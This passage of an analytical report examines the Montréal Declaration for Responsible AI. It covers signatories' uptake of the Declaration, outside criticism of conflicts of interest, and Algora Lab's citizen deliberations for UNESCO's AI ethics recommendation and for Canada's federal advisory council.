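Bretel's study is the only one found that asked signatories what they do in practice. He contacted nearly 150 organisations in autumn 2023 and got about ten interviews, so those who agreed were probably the ones most interested in ethics. He mainly concluded that AI organisations were still trying to understand the ethical and legal problems of their own situations. This conclusion is modest, even though Dilhac was one of his supervisors and Université de Montréal helped fund the work, ties that might have led to a flattering report.

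Many organisations with only a distant connection to computing signed because they read the Declaration as a general ethics charter. Some interviewees traced their interest in ethics to harassment, bereavement, plagiarism or identity theft. They often used "responsibility" as another word for ethics.

The signatories' practices varied. One wanted to show users how its model reasoned so that they could draw their own conclusions. It also wanted to share responsibility with users and avoid legal claims. At another, the engineers delegated responsibility to an ethicist who supervised projects from design to market. That gives one person a clear duty to look for problems, but it may encourage engineers to think ethics is someone else's job, contrary to the principle of responsibility. Bretel did not establish whether any signatory had changed a product because of the Declaration.

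The Declaration's website lists other uses, some of them direct applications and others much more loosely connected. In its activity report for 2018–2022, the Montréal Declaration (2022) team covered initiatives based on the principles or merely "inspired by" them. The clearest case of adoption is OBVIA's French-language grid of questions for AI professionals and policymakers. The grid is based on the ten principles, according to the Montréal Declaration's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration*. Dilhac co-directs work at OBVIA, however, so this is not very independent evidence. The same page lists a 2022 guide to AI in healthcare from the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal, a teaching hospital that signed the Declaration. This shows a shared interest, but the hospital did not necessarily base its guide on the principles.

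The Declaration may come closest to enforceable rules in health. Its site includes the Montréal Declaration's *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities* (2023) and a model code of ethics for health professionals who use AI. Catherine Régis, one of the Declaration's authors, wrote the code with Marco Laverdière. A professional order that adopted the code could discipline members who broke it, but the site doesn't report that any order has adopted it.

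Other projects use the Declaration's name or received money through it. A project on access to AI for people with disabilities received C$13,276. A summer school on AI and human rights had about 40 participants from 20 countries in June 2023, and a Montréal theatre company began developing a play about responsible AI. These projects are education and research, and they don't show that a company or government adopted the principles.

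The site also features a 2021 report on AI in finance from Quebec's financial regulator, which had signed the Declaration. A regulator's recommendations can influence banks and insurers, but the site describes the report only as "linked" to the Declaration. None of the initiatives the site highlights is a statute or regulation. Algora Lab held a roundtable to review the Declaration on 1 February 2023, more than four years after its launch, according to the Montréal Declaration's *News about the declaration*. Bretel records that some of the Declaration's authors met that day to discuss how to put it into practice.

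### Criticism from outside

Outside scholars have written more about Quebec's AI sector than about the Declaration itself. Colleret and Gingras studied public funding and found that a few people advised governments on AI, ran the organisations that received the money and benefited from the results. Bengio had direct links to 77 of the 88 administrators and advisers in their network. A government committee co-chaired by the rector of Université de Montréal recommended C$80 million for Mila, which the university had helped to found. The committee cited Mila's contribution to thinking about responsible AI as one of its reasons. Colleret and Gingras stressed that none of this broke the law.

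Their findings raise doubts about the Declaration's independence, since the same university launched it and work on ethics helped to justify the funding. Dilhac objected to companies writing ethical principles, yet Joëlle Pineau, one of the 18 people credited with the text, directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal while also teaching at McGill. Bengio had co-founded Element AI, which lobbied the Quebec government, a role not listed in the credits. Most of the other authors were academics, many of them in philosophy, law or public health, so this was not an industry text. But the authors could have disclosed such interests next to their names. No published reply to this criticism turned up.

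In a thesis, Senneville Robert compares the Declaration's consultation with the one for Quayside, a planned high-tech district in Toronto. Drawing on twelve interviews and a review of newspapers, Senneville Robert concludes that structural conditions explain why Montréal's AI community identifies more strongly with "ethical and responsible" development than Toronto's. If so, the Declaration may be partly a product of the city's interest in ethics and should not be credited with all of it.

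The best evidence on company practice concerns AI guidance in general. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents and surveyed 130 people who worked on AI. They quoted the Declaration's clause on citizens' deliberation as an example of guidance meant to redistribute power. Although 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public in developing it. As a reason for involving others, 58% cited understanding stakeholders' needs, while just 11% cited giving affected people agency. Most outside involvement came late, when people tested a prototype or an interface and could no longer change the system's purpose.

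These companies were not necessarily breaking the Declaration, because the survey did not specifically sample signatories and the clause on deliberation covers only public AI systems that significantly affect citizens' lives. But the results do suggest that companies rarely involve the public just because a document recommends it. Legal pressure may work better. Only 28% of respondents cited legal requirements as a reason for involving stakeholders, but those who did ranked them second in importance among all motives. That supports Dilhac's plan to turn the principles into law, although this is the step with the least evidence so far.

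## How did the lab's deliberations for UNESCO and Canada work?

In 2020 Algora Lab applied the Montréal method to a text that governments would vote on. UNESCO's member states had asked the agency in November 2019 to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and a group of experts produced a draft the following spring. The draft, *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), contained values, principles and 11 sets of policy actions. UNESCO then sought comments through an online survey, national and regional meetings, and a deliberation open to citizens. It assigned the deliberation to Algora Lab, which ran it with Mila. Mila and the governments of Quebec and Canada funded the deliberation.

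Noiseau and colleagues point out that AI guidelines from around the world tend to include the same principles, but that the meanings of those principles vary. This was the team's reason for preferring deliberation here. A survey could confirm that people in Senegal and Peru both favour fairness, but the team hoped that discussion would bring out what each group thought fairness required where they lived.

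### Workshops and webinars

The sessions ran from 15 July to 10 August 2020, according to Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020). The team had planned to meet people in person, but the pandemic forced most of the work online. In all, 611 people from 54 countries took part, in two formats.

The main format was a workshop in which 8 to 10 people spent two and three-quarter hours on a single theme. The lab counted 37 of these workshops, with 287 participants. Each group was supposed to have equal numbers of men and women, a range of ages, and members from marginalised communities and from fields such as education, care and industry. The other 324 people attended 11 sessions that the team called "délibinaires", a cross between a deliberation and a webinar. These lasted about two hours and had roughly 30 people each.

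The team did not regard the webinars as full deliberation, because the webinars left less time for argument and gave people little chance to revise their opinions or reach a common decision. Fewer than half of the 611 participants usually reported took part in full deliberation, and the rest attended webinars.

The team divided UNESCO's draft into seven themes: access to data, diversity and inclusion, education, the environment, trust, responsibility, and accountability. Each came with an illustrated prospective scenario, as in Montréal. But the Montréal tables had mostly come up with their own proposals, whereas these groups judged clauses that experts had already written. They applied three tests:

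- **Sufficiency:** can the clause answer the main ethical questions in the story?
- **Relevance:** does it fit the use of AI in the story?
- **Applicability:** could anyone put it into practice in a particular setting?

Suppose the story is about translation software that keeps referring to female doctors as men. The May draft called for ways for users to report stereotypes. This measure is clearly relevant, but it may be insufficient if nobody has to correct the software, and inapplicable in a country with no authority to receive the reports. Participants could also reword a clause or propose a new policy.

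Local facilitators recruited participants for each workshop, led the discussion and wrote the summary. The lab found them through academic, professional, diplomatic and personal networks, trained them individually, and assigned two team members to help them. Because the facilitators spoke the participants' language and knew local customs, people probably talked more freely than they would have to a visitor from Montréal. But the arrangement also gave one person per workshop a lot of influence over who came and what the lab heard afterwards.

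### Whose arguments did the lab collect?

Men and women took part in almost equal numbers, and 41% of those who answered a survey afterwards said they belonged to a marginalised group. The participants were otherwise far from typical of the world's population. The team reported that 73% had a university degree and 65% of survey respondents were between 18 and 34. It reached nobody aged 65 to 74, and people without an internet connection could not join.

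Noiseau and colleagues accepted that the group was unrepresentative, but replied that they had never wanted a representative sample of the world's population. They were looking for arguments on which people converged. This defence is reasonable up to a point, since an objection to a clause can be good even if only one person raises it. But the objections raised depend on who attends, and a farmer with no internet connection might have had something to add on access to data.

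The defence is weaker for the convergence across cultures. The team found some shared positions, but saw them more clearly in countries that held several workshops and where participants had similar education, social class and knowledge of AI. Agreement among young graduates may therefore only reflect their similar backgrounds.

### Tokenism and hidden dissent

The sharpest criticism came from inside the process, at a separate session held by Indigenous people from several countries on 11 August, a day after the lab's closing date for the workshops. They called UNESCO's consultation tokenistic, meaning that it included them superficially or for appearances. Some thought the agenda and even the results had been fixed in advance. The group asked UNESCO to involve Indigenous peoples properly and from the start.

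The team largely conceded the point and accepted that it applied to some extent to its own work. It knew of no earlier UNESCO consultation on AI specifically with Indigenous peoples, and the experts had written the draft without them. The team blamed the tight schedule. UNESCO dated its next draft 7 September, less than four weeks after the session. The team also said it had tried to include very critical opinions in its report.

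That draft, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), only partly addressed the critics' concerns. It added Indigenous communities to clauses on environmental AI, cultural heritage and monitoring. But the May version had said that any system for governing AI should invite representatives of Indigenous communities to participate, and the experts reduced this to a general requirement that governance be "inclusive". This was arguably the clause that mattered most to the critics, who had asked for a say in decisions.

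Noiseau and colleagues also discussed objections to deliberation in general. One is that seeking agreement pushes out people who won't compromise. In a French consultation on nanotechnology, a participant insisted that the technology served only to control living things for private profit. The organisers eventually excluded him and attributed the episode to a recruitment failure. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe has argued more broadly that a supposedly rational consensus can conceal the views of whoever is dominant. Feminist critics add that deliberation favours impartial, general arguments over personal experience, and that women tend to speak less than men in mixed groups.

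The lab organised two sessions for women and non-binary people, helped with one for Mi'kmaq people (an Indigenous people in Canada), and held others for young people. It also encouraged facilitators to record positions that the group could not reconcile, although most workshops reached agreement.

Recording dissent works well against the worry that consensus hides it. Separate sessions are more of a compromise, since they make it easier to speak but don't require anyone outside the group to respond. Neither measure helps people who reject AI altogether, a problem the Montréal workshops also had. The September draft accommodated them slightly by offering societies a basis "to accept or reject AI technologies", words that were not in the May version.

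### Did the dialogue change UNESCO's text?

The team credited the dialogue with five changes of emphasis in the September draft. The table compares these changes with the May version and with the opening sections and headings of the final text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021.

| Change the team credited to the dialogue | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text: opening sections and headings |
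|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal power between countries | States should prevent AI monopolies | Poorer countries are more exposed to exploitation by large technology companies; advanced countries owe them solidarity | "No country" should be left behind |
| Local context | AI developers should respect local customs and religious traditions | States should also support local policymaking and involve local communities in environmental AI | The framework is "multicultural" |
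| Intersectional view of discrimination | List of personal characteristics that do not affect human dignity | Longer list; one clause on technological divides that compound gender inequality | General references to discrimination and gender equality |
| Information and communication | Little beyond a suggestion about fact-checking | Clauses on disinformation, hate speech and journalism | A separate policy area |
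| Emotions and relationships | Research on people's long-term interaction with AI | Clauses on teachers and students, patients and families, and robots | Policy areas for education and for health and social well-being |

Four of the five changes are easy to find in the September draft, though two of them built on clauses the experts had already written in May. It is doubtful whether the draft includes the fifth, an intersectional view, which considers how forms of discrimination combine. For example, a hiring system might treat disabled women worse than both disabled men and other women. A longer list of characteristics doesn't address that, and the word "intersectional" does not appear in the draft.

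Showing that the dialogue caused the changes is much harder. The September draft also followed more than 800 responses to the online survey and regional meetings with over 500 people. Together with the dialogue, these produced more than 50,000 comments. Communication is one of UNESCO's main fields, so many readers of the May draft could have noticed how little it contained about it. Better evidence would be an unusual proposal or phrase that appeared in the lab's report and the new draft but in none of the other comments.

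Accounts of the lab's role vary. UNESCO reported about 500 attendees at the deliberation workshops and credited unnamed "partners". *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published by CIDOB, a Barcelona research centre on international affairs, names Mila and Algora Lab as the leaders and repeats the figure of 611. The Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI* gives the lab the most credit, attributing the Recommendation to the lab's report and the expert committee's work without mentioning the survey or the regional meetings. Noiseau and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the dialogue had "actively contributed" to the second draft, and that it was not yet clear whether the final draft would keep citizens' views.

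Member states decided the final text, and some of their changes weakened it. The September preamble warned against AI strategies guided only by "national and commercial interests", but the adopted preamble calls only for ethical principles to guide national strategies. This softens the point about unequal power, one of the themes the team had emphasised. The adopted text also specifies that states apply it "on a voluntary basis". The final preamble omits the Montréal Declaration, which both drafts had named.

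In October 2020 the lab invited facilitators, participants and the public to an online meeting about the changes to the draft. This was sensible, because people who criticise a draft rarely find out whether their criticisms changed it.

### The Canadian dialogue

The lab's next large project was for Canada's federal government. In 2020, the government's Advisory Council on AI had set up a Public Awareness Working Group to find out what people knew and thought about AI, and to recommend ways of involving them. Dilhac co-chaired the group, at first with Catherine Riddell, a vice-president of CIFAR. His lab and CIFAR then helped run the group's workshops, so both original co-chairs were overseeing work by their own organisations. The working group's report, *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2022), discloses these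 roles.

The group began with an online survey of about 1,200 adults in November 2020, partly to find topics that people cared about and did not already agree on. It then held 19 online workshops with 437 participants between 30 March and 13 May 2021. Thirteen were for the general public and drew 288 people from six provinces, out of 750 who had registered. The other six took place during school lessons, with 149 secondary-school students, mostly in Montréal.

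Trained university students led the discussions. In the public workshops, groups of 6 to 10 people started from a prospective scenario, as in the Montréal workshops, rather than from an expert draft, as in those for UNESCO. Each group had to agree on three priority issues. After a break, members proposed recommendations, assessed them for relevance, feasibility and effectiveness, and chose three.

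The organisers prepared 23 scenarios in eight areas, from banking to the environment. In one, Montréal's police use software that predicts street crime. It recommends sending 15 officers to a crowd outside a youth centre, where they find teenagers playing soccer to celebrate the end of their exams. The officers can see that nothing is wrong but follow the software's instruction to break up the gathering. In another, an arts society awards more than $15,000 to a robot painter trained on gallery visitors' reactions to human artists' work, and the artists demand payment for their unwilling contribution.

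Two scenarios dealt with mental health, on which the lab had published a guide during the pandemic. In one, David, who has lost his job at a slaughterhouse, receives a free subscription to an app that looks for signs of depression in his sleep, browsing and conversations. When he disconnects from his devices to rest, the app alerts a suicide-prevention organisation, and a social worker comes to his door. David is surprised but "not entirely displeased" by her visit, which makes the case harder to judge. In the other, a province wants to measure the mental health of its whole population by analysing social media messages. Citizens' groups object even though the researchers promise not to sell the data.

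### What participants said about AI

Participants worried most about police use of AI. In all nine sessions on law enforcement, they called for strict control of mass surveillance and crime prediction, and some wanted a complete ban. They also doubted that better software would address the causes of crime, and some suggested using AI to support crisis teams, therapy and prevention instead. Participants named bias and discrimination as priorities in every area, and privacy and transparency in nearly all.

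In a poll after the public workshops, 74% agreed that AI had significant social benefits, but only 42% thought these outweighed the harms, while 41% had no opinion. 71% were prepared to trust AI if public authorities regulated it. Several people objected to the poll, saying that their answers would depend on the type of AI and the regulations around it, and that the questions assumed everyone wanted AI to be adopted.

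The organisers asked participants the same six questions at the start and end of each session, which was a good way to test whether deliberation changes minds. But the working group published only the answers from the end, so readers can't tell whether the discussion changed participants' views. The workshops also took place more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the opinions are about an earlier generation of AI.

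### Who stayed away

The Canadian participants were even less typical than those in the UNESCO dialogue. Among the adults who gave their details, 91% had a university degree, and only one person had neither a degree nor a college diploma. The organisers had written to more than 350 community organisations, but the sessions took up to three hours, required a good internet connection and were held only in English or French.

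The lab's plain-language deliberation guide was meant to keep people without technical knowledge from deciding they weren't qualified to take part. The Montréal Declaration team credits it jointly to the lab and OBVIA, in partnership with CIFAR. The working group admitted that the guide had failed to attract people without a degree or an existing interest in AI. People who expect to feel out of place at a workshop are unlikely to read a guide to it first. The guide may be more useful to a library or community group that already has an audience and wants to hold its own discussion.

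The organisers also tried to arrange workshops with Indigenous communities but held none. They cited a lack of time, money and existing relationships, and postponed this work to a second phase, expected in 2023. Less than a year earlier, Indigenous participants in the UNESCO dialogue had told the lab that it was involving them too late. The lab evidently understood the criticism, since its members published it in May 2021, but it made a worse version of the same mistake in the Canadian project.

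### Eight recommendations

The working group asked the federal government to:

1. fund a national network for sharing materials on AI and public deliberation;
2. include questions about AI in regular national surveys;
3. support a free online course on AI;
4. hold further public dialogues on which uses of AI serve the public interest;
5. run a long-term information campaign;
6. pay for ten years of work on diversity and accessibility in public engagement;
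7. make high-speed internet affordable everywhere;
8. promote public engagement and Canada's approach to responsible AI abroad.

Most of these are about education and further engagement, which fits the group's mandate to raise awareness and "foster trust" in AI. But that mandate limited how far the group could act on participants' firmest demands. On policing, participants wanted strict controls, while the group recommended that the government consult communities before making policy. This gives some support to critics who fear that deliberation can replace political decisions, though the group did publish the demand for controls in its findings and referred readers to a separate, fuller report on the workshops.

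Dilhac's two roles also matter here because several recommendations would create more work of the kind his lab does. The eighth recommends promoting an approach and names the Montréal Declaration among the Canadian initiatives behind it. The group was frank about its failures, so he probably did not use the report simply to advertise the method. Still, an independent evaluator might have asked whether another round of workshops was the best use of the money. The Advisory Council approved further work aimed specifically at Indigenous, marginalised and under-consulted communities.
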